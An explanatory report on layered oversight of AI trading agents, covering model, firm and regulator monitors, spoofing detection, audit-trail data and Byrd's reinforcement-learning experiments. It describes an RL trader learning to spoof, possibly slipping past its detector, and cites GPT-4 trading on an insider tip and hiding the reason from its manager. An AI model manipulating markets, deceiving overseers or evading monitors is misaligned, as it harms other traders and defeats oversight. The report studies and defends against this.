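# Oversight of AI trading systems by model, firm and regulator

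## AI trading systems and the proposal for three levels of oversight

An AI trading system is software that uses machine learning to help decide what to buy or sell in a financial market, when, and at what price. Some only supply a forecast to a human trader or an older program, while a trading agent decides on orders and places them itself.

AI trading systems need oversight because trades are hard to reverse and a program can send thousands of bad orders before a person notices the first. Checks can happen at three levels: beside the model, inside the firm that runs it, and at the exchange or regulator that monitors many firms. Each level can produce safety feedback, which is any signal about harmful behaviour that someone then uses to retrain, block, restrict, revalidate or punish. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a design for linking the levels into one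 system.

### The path of an order

Suppose a trading agent at an investment firm forecasts that a share's price will rise and decides to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00 or less. At this point, the order is only a short message specifying the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price limit. A monitor running alongside the model can still block it without anyone outside the firm knowing.

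The message goes next to the firm's order management system, the software that tracks what the firm has ordered and what it holds. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) places approval steps, position limits, audit logs and emergency stops at this stage, so a human trader may have to approve the order before it moves on. The order then goes through automatic checks that can reject it before it reaches the market. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, lists the usual checks: maximum order sizes, limits on the firm's total position, and price collars, which reject orders priced too far from the current market. These checks sit outside the AI, so a faulty model does not check its own orders. The firm's traders and risk staff can also use a kill switch, which cancels the system's open orders and stops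 it from sending more.

If the firm is not a member of the exchange, the order then goes through a broker that is. The broker is responsible for the orders it sends, so it runs its own checks and can refuse the order or cut off the customer.

The exchange can reject an order whose price is far out of line. Otherwise, its matching software compares the order with the order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A buy order at $10.00 trades at once if someone is offering shares at that price or lower. If not, it waits in the book, where the firm, the broker or the exchange can still cancel it. The exchange can also impose a trading halt, which pauses trading for everybody. Regulators mostly act afterwards, using the records to conduct inquiries and impose fines and bans. Some can suspend trading in a share, but regulators do not inspect individual orders as they arrive.

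### Spoofing

A test that looks at one order at a time will miss the kind of manipulation that researchers on trading agents have studied most. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. With the share from the example above, it could go like this:

1. The agent buys 1,000 shares at $10.00.
2. It shows bids, that is, offers to buy, for 50,000 shares at $9.98, low enough that they will probably not trade.
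3. It waits. Other traders take the large bids for real demand and raise their own, and the price drifts up to $10.05.
4. It sells its 1,000 shares at $10.05.
5. It cancels the bids for 50,000.

The $50 profit comes from whoever bought at the price the false bids had raised. Each message in the sequence looks ordinary. Market makers, firms that continuously quote prices to both buyers and sellers, cancel orders all day as prices move, so a cancelled bid proves very little. The evidence is the order of events and which side of the book the large orders were on.

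FMSB describes, as a conceptual possibility, an agent trained to get good execution that discovers, without anyone programming it to, that placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them changes its chance of getting a trade.

### Kinds of trading agent

How an agent could come to spoof depends on how its developers built it. A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A common one splits a large order across the day in proportion to expected trading volume, so that the buyer pays close to the day's average price. If such an algorithm spoofs, somebody either wrote a rule that tells it to or made a mistake, and a reviewer can look for the cause in the code.

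A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the market and its own holdings, takes an action such as placing or cancelling an order, and receives a reward, often the change in its profit. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The resulting strategy is stored in numerical weights that a reviewer cannot read as rules. If cancelled bids raised profits during training, the five steps above are simply a sequence of actions that earned high reward, and an overseer has to find them in the agent's behaviour.

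Language-model agents are the newest sort. Here a large language model processes news, company filings and market data, calls tools such as a price feed or a trading interface, and works through a task in several steps. Gong calls the output a "decision object": a proposed trade, for instance, together with a confidence score, a risk estimate and a written explanation. It is not yet an order, and Gong writes the difference as

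$$q_{i,t} = \Lambda_i(D_{i,t};\, A_i, S_i)$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is what agent $i$ recommends at time $t$ and $q_{i,t}$ is what reaches the market. $A_i$ is the agent's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, $S_i$ is how well supervisors can observe it and intervene, and $\Lambda_i$ stands for all the approvals and limits in between. Two firms could run the same agent, get the same recommendation, and still differ a great deal in how fast and on what scale it turns into trades. Gong did not calibrate the model to data, so the formula is only a way of keeping the recommendation and the order apart. Most of this report's subject lives inside $\Lambda$.

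Real systems mix the types. In one of FMSB's worked examples, a currency dealer streams buying and selling prices to clients. A language model turns news and central-bank documents into sentiment signals. Separate models forecast prices, compare the dealer's positions with its appetite for risk, and estimate what a trade will cost. Reinforcement learning then adjusts how the dealer executes orders and which prices it quotes, and conventional automated limits check every trade before it is sent. The language model is several steps removed from the market because it is too slow to be used any closer.

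### How much autonomy they have in late 2026

FMSB found in February 2026 that institutions make limited use of AI in trading, mostly in small modules of larger systems, such as a volume forecast or a measure of liquidity. Humans supervise those systems, and the controls around them do not rely on AI. FMSB knew of no generative AI that traded directly.

Machine learning is nonetheless common in trading. According to *Can AI be the great equaliser in e-FX?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, most banks' programs for executing and pricing currency trades have some form of it at their core, either to route orders or to update prices. But firms withhold discretion from AI. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* gives the results of a survey of 131 asset managers by the consultancy Mercer in February and March 2026. AI was part of at least one investment process at 55%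 of them, another 27% were piloting it, and 18% had not integrated it. When asked what the AI did, 73% named automation and efficiency or a "co-pilot" role.

Little had changed by the autumn. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected their own replacement to be far in the future, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

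Some reports suggest otherwise. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes major US banks giving agents real jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, another Risk.net article, a senior manager raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager to supervise them.

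All of these sources have interests at stake. Traders want to keep their jobs, and FMSB, whose members run the systems, argues in the same review that AI in trading does not clearly need its own regulatory framework. The review also relies on conversations with FMSB members, not a count of systems, and omits private individuals, some of whom can now connect their own agents to a brokerage account. Still, the surveys and interviews agree on the main point, and Gong's phrase "bounded autonomy" probably describes institutional trading at the end of 2026 well: agents recommend, or act within set limits, and people handle the exceptions.

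### Why validate more than once

Kurshan and colleagues consider the systems that would come next and criticize model risk management, the process a firm uses to validate, approve, monitor and audit its models. In US banking, that process developed around 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and around quantitative models that stayed the same between reviews. They find a fault at each stage. The initial risk rating assumes a static model and stable data. Validation happens once, before launch. Monitoring after launch is often a periodic manual review, but an adaptive system needs to be monitored in real time.

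A validation result is evidence about one version of a model in one environment. If the model keeps learning, the version in use drifts away from the version that passed. Even a fixed model meets new conditions when other traders' programs adapt to it, and a strategy that was harmless in testing may then do harm. Kurshan and colleagues take this reasoning from the study of complex adaptive systems, in which many parts adjust to one another and nobody can predict the whole by inspecting the parts.

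FMSB disagrees with the proposed remedy. It considers the existing guidance technology-neutral and notes that it already calls for ongoing performance monitoring. In its view, a model that updates itself on live data should go through the same process as any other, with real-time controls added. On this view, the problem is firms' slow review practices, which the existing rules do not require. Kurshan and colleagues also describe manual periodic review as a habit of traditional institutions. Their premise that these systems learn continuously is too broad as well. A language model with frozen weights learns nothing lasting from one trade to the next, though its behaviour can change when the supplier replaces it or someone edits its instructions or tools.

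Neither objection refutes the narrower claim that validation goes out of date, for some systems before the next review is due. FMSB comes close to accepting this in its example of reinforcement-learning market makers that run with little human input. It acknowledges that so much autonomy would create difficulties under current rules on how firms test systems.

### The architecture

*The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of "regulatory blocks", which are software modules that range from hard-coded rules to AI agents. Three of the layers match the levels of model, firm and regulator, and independent auditors make up the fourth.

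Each model has a self-regulation module that runs in the same execution environment, so Kurshan and colleagues expect it to act within milliseconds. The module monitors for falling performance and bad data, and can slow the model down or quarantine it. It also checks inputs and outputs for bias, looks for attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a language model processes), and records every intervention in a log that no one can alter.

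The firm's modules collect logs, measurements and alerts from the local modules, which may number in the thousands. They combine this data with facts that no single model has, such as the firm's position limits and its exposure if markets become illiquid. Risk officers can then spot several models failing together and restrict them. A rule engine turns mandates, such as a maximum daily loss, into machine-readable checks and sends them to every model. The firm can change a policy without redeploying the models, and the record links each decision to the version of the policy in force at the time.

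Regulators would host their own agents, which would combine anonymised, aggregated telemetry from many firms with public market data and search for collusion, growing concentration or coordinated cyberattacks. They could also issue updates that the firms' modules must enforce. To protect confidentiality, Kurshan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can recover a single firm's records, or secure multiparty computation, which lets firms calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

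The auditors' role is the least developed part of the design. Auditors provide outside assurance about the other parts, but Kurshan and colleagues describe the auditors' modules together with the regulators' and say little about how an auditor's work would differ from a regulator's.

The paper announces eight design strategies and sets out seven. Four of them carry most of the weight:

- **Specialisation** gives each layer its own job, so that a risk team or a regulator knows which control to reach for.
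- **Modularity** lets a firm replace one block when a rule changes, or add one for a new country, and leave the trading model alone.
- **Diversity** means blocks from different vendors, with different designs and degrees of autonomy, so that one attack or one flaw is less likely to defeat them all.
- **Redundancy** has blocks check each other's outputs, and lets the firm isolate one that fails or falls to an attacker.

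The other three are standard libraries of blocks, autonomy that shrinks when the stakes rise, and decentralised control. Standard libraries conflict somewhat with diversity, because if every firm takes its spoofing block from the same library, every firm gets the same blind spot. Extra detectors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kurshan and colleagues rightly reply that standard blocks need not be uniform, but they don't say how much variety a library would need.

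### A detector for spoofing at each level

Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, starting from two lines of simulation work. In the first, a research group found that a model generating orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as market making. The group then trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell spoofing from honest trading, and eventually the first model could escape detection only by becoming an honest market maker. In the second, Byrd built a reinforcement-learning trader that learned to spoof on its own, and feedback during training made the behaviour much rarer.

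The proposed architecture places both remedies beside the model, where their output can directly change what the model learns. At the firm, broader versions of the same detectors would examine the order flow of all its agents together. In the five-step example, one agent could buy and later sell the 1,000 shares while another agent at the same firm shows and cancels the 50,000 bids. The whole pattern would then appear in the firm's combined record but not in either agent's own. The firm's detector could report before launch, as part of validation, or afterwards on live trading.

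If the second agent is at a different firm, neither firm can see the whole pattern. Kurshan and colleagues therefore give the regulator detectors for spoofing patterns that span firms, and for spoofing's harmful effects on volatility and price accuracy. These detectors would log what they find and alert human investigators if it continues. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of anonymised, aggregated telemetry, because matching one firm's purchase to another firm's cancelled bids requires individual orders with times and account identities, which aggregation removes. The detectors at all three levels could work independently or as an ensemble, which combines the results of several models.

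Kurshan and colleagues report no experiment of their own. Their case study only proposes where components from earlier simulations might go, although their abstract says it shows layered controls that "quarantine harmful behavior in real time". The earlier simulations tested remedies on single models. As Kurshan and colleagues describe them, none ran detectors at the model, the firm and the regulator together. The proposal also gives no figures for how often such detectors would wrongly flag an honest market maker or how much they would delay an order.

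## What can be observed at each level

A spoofing detector can use only the records it receives, and no level holds all the relevant records. A monitor beside the model has the agent's inputs and every order the agent sends, but no information about other agents' activity. An exchange has every order in its own book, but no record of the reasons behind them. The table compares the levels. It lists the exchange and the regulator separately because they hold different data, and it includes the public feed as a baseline.

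| | Data held | Delay | Identity of the trader | Reason for an order | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public market data** | Prices, quantities and trades | Almost none | None | None | Any link between two orders from one trader |
| **Model** | One agent's inputs, memory, tool calls, reasoning or rewards, and orders | Milliseconds, by design | Known, for this agent only | Fullest here, though the agent's own explanation may be false | Other agents' orders; the firm's total position |
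| **Firm** | Orders, positions and approvals for all its agents, on every market it uses | Near real time for orders; daily for reconciled positions | Known, inside the firm | Partial, if the firm logs it | Other firms' orders |
| **Exchange** | Every order, change and cancellation in its own book | Almost none | The member firm; the client or algorithm in some countries | None | Other exchanges and most linked products |
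| **US securities regulators** | Share and options orders from all US exchanges | Five days for final linked records | An anonymous customer code; the name on request from the broker | None | Futures, foreign markets, the program behind an order |

### Anonymous data and the missing sequence

Anyone can subscribe to a feed of the order book, but the feed doesn't identify traders. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that nobody can trace two orders in public data to the same actor or reconstruct one trader's sequence of actions as a result.

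The evidence for spoofing is the order of a trader's actions. Byrd gives an example in which a trader buys shares, places three bids just under the best price, sells the shares, and cancels the three bids. This sequence fits spoofing. In a second sequence, the trader takes the same eight actions in a different order, placing a bid and canceling it, selling, placing two more bids, buying, and canceling both. Spoofing doesn't explain the last two bids, because they come just before a purchase, when a higher price would cost the trader money. The public feed doesn't show who sent each message, so either set could have come from eight different people.

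Researchers who wanted to find spoofing in real markets therefore needed private data. Byrd describes several attempts. A neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump scheme, in which manipulators push a price up and then sell, but not spoofing. Another team identified likely spoofing using records from a Brazilian brokerage that gave each trader a consistent anonymous code. A third team used data from Chinese regulators to identify the days on which spoofing had happened. Byrd ran all the experiments in a simulated market, where every action can be traced to the agent that took it.

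The Brazilian data had no names either. To find a suspicious sequence of orders, an observer needs a code that stays the same across orders, and can ask for the name later.

### What regulators' records add

US regulators can observe orders, cancellations and trades in US shares and options through a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, ordered the exchanges to build it in 2012, and they reported it complete in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the CAT is the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. Before it existed, they had to combine records from separate systems, which was slow and prone to error, and the records often had too few fields in common to be matched.

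The customer code is created in two steps. A broker transforms the customer's tax number into an interim value and sends only that value, so the CAT never receives the tax number. A separate part of the CAT then transforms the value into the final code, which the broker never sees and which is the same for that customer at every broker. In January, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) removed names, addresses and birth years from the system, for companies as well as individuals. To identify the customer behind a code, a regulator must now ask the broker that reported the account. The order kept the code, which the exchanges said lets them follow one customer across exchanges, brokers and accounts.

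The code is of limited use for overseeing trading agents because it identifies only the customer. If a fund runs forty agents through its accounts, the code identifies the fund behind an order but not the agent that placed it.

The CAT is also slow. Regulators get the final version, with all the events in an order's life linked together, at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade. They used to get provisional links by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade. The SEC's March *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), which has the same title as the January order, approved a cost-cutting package under which the operator produces provisional links only when the SEC asks, instead of daily. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and its first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, more than four times what the SEC had estimated in 2016.

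On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT database from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The trade outlet FTF News quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as expecting the transition to last until late 2027.

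In the European Union, an investment firm's report of a trade must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. This requirement, set out in Delegated Regulation 2017/590, has applied since January 2018. The firm chooses each algorithm's identifying code, but must use it consistently and cannot reassign it to another algorithm. The report is due by the end of the next working day.

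These reports cover only trades, so they omit cancelled bids. In the spoofing example from the previous section, they would include the purchase and sale of 1,000 shares but not the bids for 50,000. To find the bids, a regulator must ask the exchange, which has to keep records of all orders, including their algorithm codes, and provide them on request. The regulation ties each algorithm code to a set of computer code or a trading strategy. This suits a fixed-rule algorithm better than a reinforcement-learning agent, whose behaviour can change through new weights while its program stays the same. Each firm also makes up its own algorithm codes, so two firms that rent the same model will report it under unrelated codes.

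In India, the exchange issues the identifier. Under a February 2025 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the market regulator, the exchange registers each algorithm that retail investors run through their brokers, and the algorithm's orders must carry its identifier. If users cannot see an algorithm's logic, the provider must register it again whenever that logic changes. After several postponements, the rules began to apply to all brokers in April 2026. An Indian exchange therefore has some information about a registered algorithm before its first order arrives, while a European exchange receives a code that means little until the firm explains it.

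### One spoof, split four ways

How much these records help depends on how the spoofer distributes the orders. In the earlier example, false bids for 50,000 shares help someone make $50 by buying and selling 1,000.

If a single agent does all of this through one account on one exchange, every level except the public can assemble the whole pattern. The monitor beside the model can detect it first, in time to block the sale, but only if it keeps a history, because each order would pass a check on its own. The firm has the same messages in its order management system, the exchange has them in its book, and the CAT has them days later.

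If one agent trades the 1,000 shares through one account and another shows and cancels the bids through a second account at the same firm, the firm is the lowest level at which both activities can be observed. Kurshan and colleagues want a firm-wide detector for this case.

The exchange may also have both halves, but if the firm sends them through two brokers, they arrive from two different members and look unrelated unless the orders identify the client. The CAT would give both accounts the same customer code if they have the same owner. Two funds under one manager have different owners, but the CAT might still link them through the manager, because its definition of a customer also includes anyone whose trading instructions the broker may accept for the account.

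**Two firms on one exchange.** The exchange is now the lowest level that can see the full sequence, in one book and timed by one clock, but it can't tell from one episode whether the firms are working together. The firm that shows the bids makes no money from them, because the $50 goes to the other firm. The two may have a common owner or a private deal, or the bids may have been ordinary market making and the other firm was lucky. If the same two firms produce the same sequence fifty times, luck becomes a poor explanation, but the exchange still can't tell from its order records whether the firms have an agreement or their agents have learned to respond to each other. To find out, investigators would have to examine the firms' contracts, messages and agent logs.

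**Two exchanges, or linked products.** An agent might trade the 1,000 shares on one exchange and show the false bids on another. Traders compare prices across exchanges, so bids on one can move the price on the other. Each exchange has only half the pattern. The firm and the agent's own monitor have all of it immediately, and the CAT has it after five days. If the activity is also split between two firms, only the CAT has the whole pattern.

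Even the CAT may not be enough when spoofing involves linked products. A spoofer could place false bids in a share and take the profit in an option on that share. The CAT covers both, but it no longer links market makers' options quotes into order histories because the SEC dropped that requirement in December 2024 to save money. If the profit comes from a future on a share index, the CAT doesn't cover the futures trade, because another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures. The firm's own books still include both the false bids and the futures trade.

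A regulator can observe more firms, but a firm can observe more of its own activity, across every market and product, so a higher level does not always have a better view. The firm also profits from the trades, which is a good reason not to leave the monitoring to it.

### Finding out why an agent acted

A complete record of orders does not show whether they were spoofing, because US commodities law defines the offence by the intent to cancel a bid or offer before it trades. Byrd notes that the CFTC's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Investigators can look for a human trader's intent in emails and chat messages, but for a trading agent they need records of what information it had and what it was trying to do.

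*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on language-model trading agents to find out whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from an agent's records alone, without asking the agent. In an invented example, an agent receives a falsified headline on Day 1 about an upgrade of Nvidia's shares and stores the belief that the outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 leads to a review.

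The survey lists ten signals that would help the reviewer. They run from the most commonly recorded in the research to the least:

1. **Reasoning and confidence**: the agent's statement that the upgrade "signals upside", at 90% confidence.
2. **Time-stamped inputs**: the headline, with its source and time of arrival. The original news feed turns out not to contain it.
3. **Model version and configuration**: which model, prompt and settings were running on each day.
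4. **Messages between agents**: the analyst agent passing its belief to the trader agent.
5. **Evaluation over time**: the agent's earlier calls at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time.
6. **State and memory**: the stored belief, with the dates on which the agent wrote and read it.
7. **The order linked to its intent**: the Day 5 order, tied to the belief behind it and to a check that it was within the agent's mandate.
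8. **Human intervention**: who approved the order.
9. **External records**: the broker's statement, which has 2,800 shares where the agent's own books have 3,000.
10. **Replay on identical inputs**: the Day 5 decision, run again with and without the headline.

Nine of the ten items on the list have to come from the model or the firm. The exception is the external records, which are near the bottom.

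Ren and colleagues also rank evidence as an auditor would, by how little it depends on the party under review. The weakest evidence is the agent's own account of its work, followed by internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory, then tests in which someone reruns the agent or puts it under stress, and then inspection of the model's internal workings. The strongest is confirmation from an exchange, a broker or a public blockchain. They conclude that firms should not approve any stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's own account.

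There is good reason to rank the agent's own account last. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received an insider tip. It used the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. An auditor who relied on the agent's report would have accepted a false explanation. In another experiment, AI agents set prices. The model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

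An agent's intent is hard to establish from these sources. A broker's statement is excellent evidence of how many shares the agent bought, but it doesn't show why. The agent's explanation addresses that question directly but is the least reliable item on the list. Inspecting the model could in principle give a more independent answer, but it generally requires access to the model's weights or output probabilities, and a firm that rents a model from a supplier may have neither. Rerunning the model on identical inputs is of limited help because leading models do not always repeat their decisions.

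Ren and colleagues then checked the studies for five elements they consider necessary to reconstruct a decision: the time-stamped inputs, the reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Alpha Arena, a public contest in which language models traded cryptocurrency with real money, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the link to each order. Authority-Inference Separation, a design that requires an agent to obtain a one-time token for each trade, recorded the intent of each order, the human approvals and the version of the policy in force, but not the reasoning.

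This finding covers only published research. A bank may log a good deal that no academic paper describes, and researchers studying how to build a profitable agent have little reason to save records for an auditor. Ren and colleagues also call their coding provisional, since they could read some of the studies only in summary. But nearly all the evidence on how these agents behave comes from the same research, so the gap matters even if some firms keep better logs. The survey found only two studies that dealt with audits, incident reviews or examinations by a supervisor.

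Even complete logs might not be enough to diagnose a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark, from outside finance, that tests methods for diagnosing failures in teams of AI agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### Reasons below, joint effects above

At the model level, the evidence of why an agent made a trade depends on the kind of agent. A fixed-rule algorithm has code that can be read, and a language-model agent produces text that may give its reasons, though the text may be false. A reinforcement-learning trader leaves only a record of market states, actions and rewards. If its reward rose whenever it cancelled large bids after a sale, that is strong evidence of what it learned in training, but this evidence exists only in the training records, so an exchange could not get it by watching the agent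 trade.

No single firm's records can show whether agents at different firms herd, collude or fail together, as Ren and colleagues observe. They cite a simulation of lending in which every agent passed its own fairness check, but the agents as a group put one set of borrowers at a disadvantage. Better monitoring of each model would not have caught this, because no agent broke its own rules. The survey found no study that recorded coordination between firms in a live market, which is the evidence a supervisor would most need.

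Sending all the data to the regulator would still involve a trade-off. The cost of storing orders in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is already a problem, and including an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning would add far more data for each order. These records would also contain the firm's trading strategy, which the firm has good reason to keep out of a shared database.

A more modest arrangement would leave the reasons with the firm and let the regulator use algorithm identifiers to request the right ones. Suppose a regulator finds the two-firm pattern in its order records and wants to know why one of the agents placed its bids. In the EU or India, the code on the order can lead to a particular program, whose logs the regulator can then demand. In the US, the regulator goes from the customer code to the broker and then to the customer, who has to work out which of its agents sent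 the order. The records the regulator receives depend on what the firm chose to save, because Ren and colleagues found no supervisory text that prescribes a format for an agent's records.

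## Training and checking the model itself

Firms, exchanges and regulators can block an order or punish it afterwards, but only an agent's developers can make the agent less likely to choose it. With a reinforcement-learning trader, they can do this through the reward. Byrd's 2022 study is the main experiment on this idea, and Kurshan and colleagues later based the model level of their design on it.

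*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had already modelled spoofing as a reinforcement learning problem to find out what encourages traders to do it. Byrd instead imagined an honest developer who asks an agent only for profit, and tested whether the agent would spoof anyway and whether the developer could prevent it.

### The simulated market and the detector

The market has 1,010 background traders. Five hundred place bids and offers at random around a private valuation, and another 500 trade when the market price differs from their own estimate of value. The remaining ten are fast traders that forecast the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. A spoofer's false bids can directly mislead only these ten, because the others do not read the book. The agent under test reaches the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the ten book-readers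 take between 21 and 399 microseconds, so the agent is always at least 600 times faster.

Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it for 1,160 simulated market days, including 200 with an honest version that placed no false bids. The spoofer made its money from traders that read the order book. The other thousand traders did slightly better than usual, presumably because the order-book readers could no longer exploit them.

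These runs supplied the training data for a detector. Byrd cut each trader's record into blocks of twenty orders and cancellations, and labelled a block as spoofing if it came from the hand-written program with its false bids switched on. That gave 2,611,707 blocks, of which 84,666 (3.2%) were spoofing. The detector is a neural network that takes one block and returns a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. On a held-out test set of about 522,000 blocks, the final version raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. It needed only two facts about each action: whether the trader was placing or cancelling an order, and whether the order was to buy or to sell. Adding price and quantity did not improve it.

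Results this good usually mean the task was easy. All the spoofing came from variations on a single program. The labels also depend on which program sent a block, so even a harmless block from the spoofer counts as spoofing. The detector may therefore have learned the program's habits as much as the manipulation. The listed background traders include no market maker, the honest trader most easily confused with a spoofer, and a detector that ignores order size might have trouble telling the two apart.

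### A profit-seeking agent that learned to spoof

The learning agent receives only the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It can take six actions: buy at once, place a bid slightly below the market, sell everything, cancel its open orders, refresh its bids, or do nothing. Its reward makes no reference to spoofing and is the profit or loss in dollars when it sells, less a small cost for every message to the exchange.

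For each situation and action, the agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking that action. It then chooses an action at random using the softmax rule, which gives each action a weight of $e^Q$ and a probability equal to its share of the total weight, so actions with higher Q are more likely. Each agent trained for ten market days before a ten-day evaluation.

As a control, Byrd first gave the agent only three actions: buying at once, selling and doing nothing. It earned about $405 a day, and the detector's score stayed at practically zero. With all six actions available, the agent learned to spoof. The detector's average score rose to 0.755, and the agent's mean daily profit reached $120,997 at the most profitable bid size. The agent also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks came from false bids that other traders accepted.

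Nobody told the agent to spoof, but the developer had given it the actions it needed to do so. It could refresh bids so that they stayed close to the market without trading, as the hand-written spoofer did, and Byrd fixed the size of the bids in advance. The agent had to learn when to use each action. The result still supports the warning to honest developers, because each of the six actions is ordinary on its own.

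Research outside this simulation also supports the finding. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when spoofing is the best strategy for a market maker that seeks profit and is averse to holding a large inventory. Their result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in their model, where no available action is a spoof in itself. Using Nasdaq data, they found that the algorithm would learn to spoof in every stock they examined, at some range of risk tolerance. It spoofs more often when it is less averse to inventory, and less readily when the gap between the best buy and sell prices is narrow.

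The mechanism is clear in their data. In April 2023, orders to buy Apple shares at the market price arrived 0.525 times a second when bids heavily outweighed offers in the order book, and 0.060 times a second when offers heavily outweighed bids. A trader who could shift the balance toward bids would therefore find buyers faster. But these figures cover imbalances of every origin, and the argument holds only if traders respond in much the same way to an imbalance that one firm has faked.

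### Reward shaping

Byrd tried two ways of feeding the detector's score back to the agent. Reward shaping reduces the profit that the agent learns from:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

If the agent sells at a $1,000 profit after a sequence that the detector scores at 0.9, it learns as if it had made $100. An honest trade that makes $300 and scores 0.02 counts as $294, so the agent comes to prefer it. The term comes from a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues for helping an agent find its best strategy faster, but here the purpose is to change which strategy is best.

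The formula applies only when the agent closes a position at a profit. If it also applied to losses, a $1,000 loss at a score of 0.9 would count as only $100, so spoofing would reduce the agent's penalty for losing money.

Because the discount is proportional, a large enough temptation survives it. If honest trading earns $r_h$ with a score of zero and spoofing earns $r_s$, spoofing remains the better choice unless

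$$\Theta > 1 - \frac{r_h}{r_s}$$

Byrd also wrote two fixed strategies for comparison, an honest one that earned $517 a day and a spoofing one that earned $48,627. If an agent had only those two options, the detector would have to score the spoofing above 0.989 for honesty to be more profitable, but its average score for that strategy was 0.842. This comparison is rough because the score that matters is the one at the moment of sale, which may be higher than the average. Still, it suggests that a developer should base the penalty on the profit at stake as well as the detector's confidence.

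### Action reranking

Reranking leaves the reward alone and changes the choice. Before the agent acts, the detector scores each candidate action as if the agent had already added it to its recent history. The agent multiplies each action's value by one minus that score, and then applies the softmax rule:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q_a(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j(1-\Theta_j)}}$$

For example, an agent might choose between an action with a value of 3, which the detector scores at 0.9, and another with a value of 1, which the detector scores at zero. Without the correction, the agent picks the flagged action 88% of the time. The correction reduces that action's value from 3 to 0.3, and the agent then picks it 33% of the time.

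The correction can make suspected spoofing more likely when both values are negative, as could happen when the agent holds a losing position and every option costs money. If the flagged action has a value of −3 and the other action −1, the agent picks the flagged action 12% of the time without the correction. Multiplying −3 by 0.1 gives −0.3, which is better than −1, so the flagged action's share rises to 67%.

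Multiplication pulls a flagged value towards zero, which penalises the action only if the value was positive. Values in this market can be negative because every message costs money and losses count in full. Byrd does not report how often they were negative. Subtracting a penalty, as in $Q_a - \lambda\Theta_a$, would lower a flagged action's value whatever its sign. With λ set to 4, the flagged action's share would be 17% in the first example and below 1% in the second.

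Reranking needs the detector to run at every decision. If the detector fails, the agent goes back to values it learned from undiscounted profits. Reward shaping changes those values during training, so a firm could in principle run the trained agent without the detector.

### How much manipulation remained

The table gives daily averages. The last column is the mean loss of the traders that read the order book, excluding the one nearest the exchange, which Byrd reports separately.

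| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Loss per book-reading trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest fixed strategy** | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| **Spoofing fixed strategy** | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
| **Learner without guidance** | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| **Learner with reranking** | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| **Learner with reward shaping** | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents avoid spoofing and still earn about forty times as much as the honest ones. Guidance also eliminated the occasional huge losses, but it reduced profit. The reranked agent made 35% of the $61,764 earned by the unguided agent that bid for 2,500 shares, and 18% of the profit of the most profitable unguided agent, which bid for 1,500 shares.

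The forty-fold profit is also a reason for suspicion. The book-readers lost about fifty times as much with a guided agent in the market as with the honest strategy, and more than half as much as with the hand-written spoofing strategy. Yet the reranked agent's detector score was only a twentieth of the spoofing strategy's. The guided agents may have found a legitimate use for passive bids, which neither honest agent could place, or they may have kept misleading the book-readers with sequences that the detector did not recognise.

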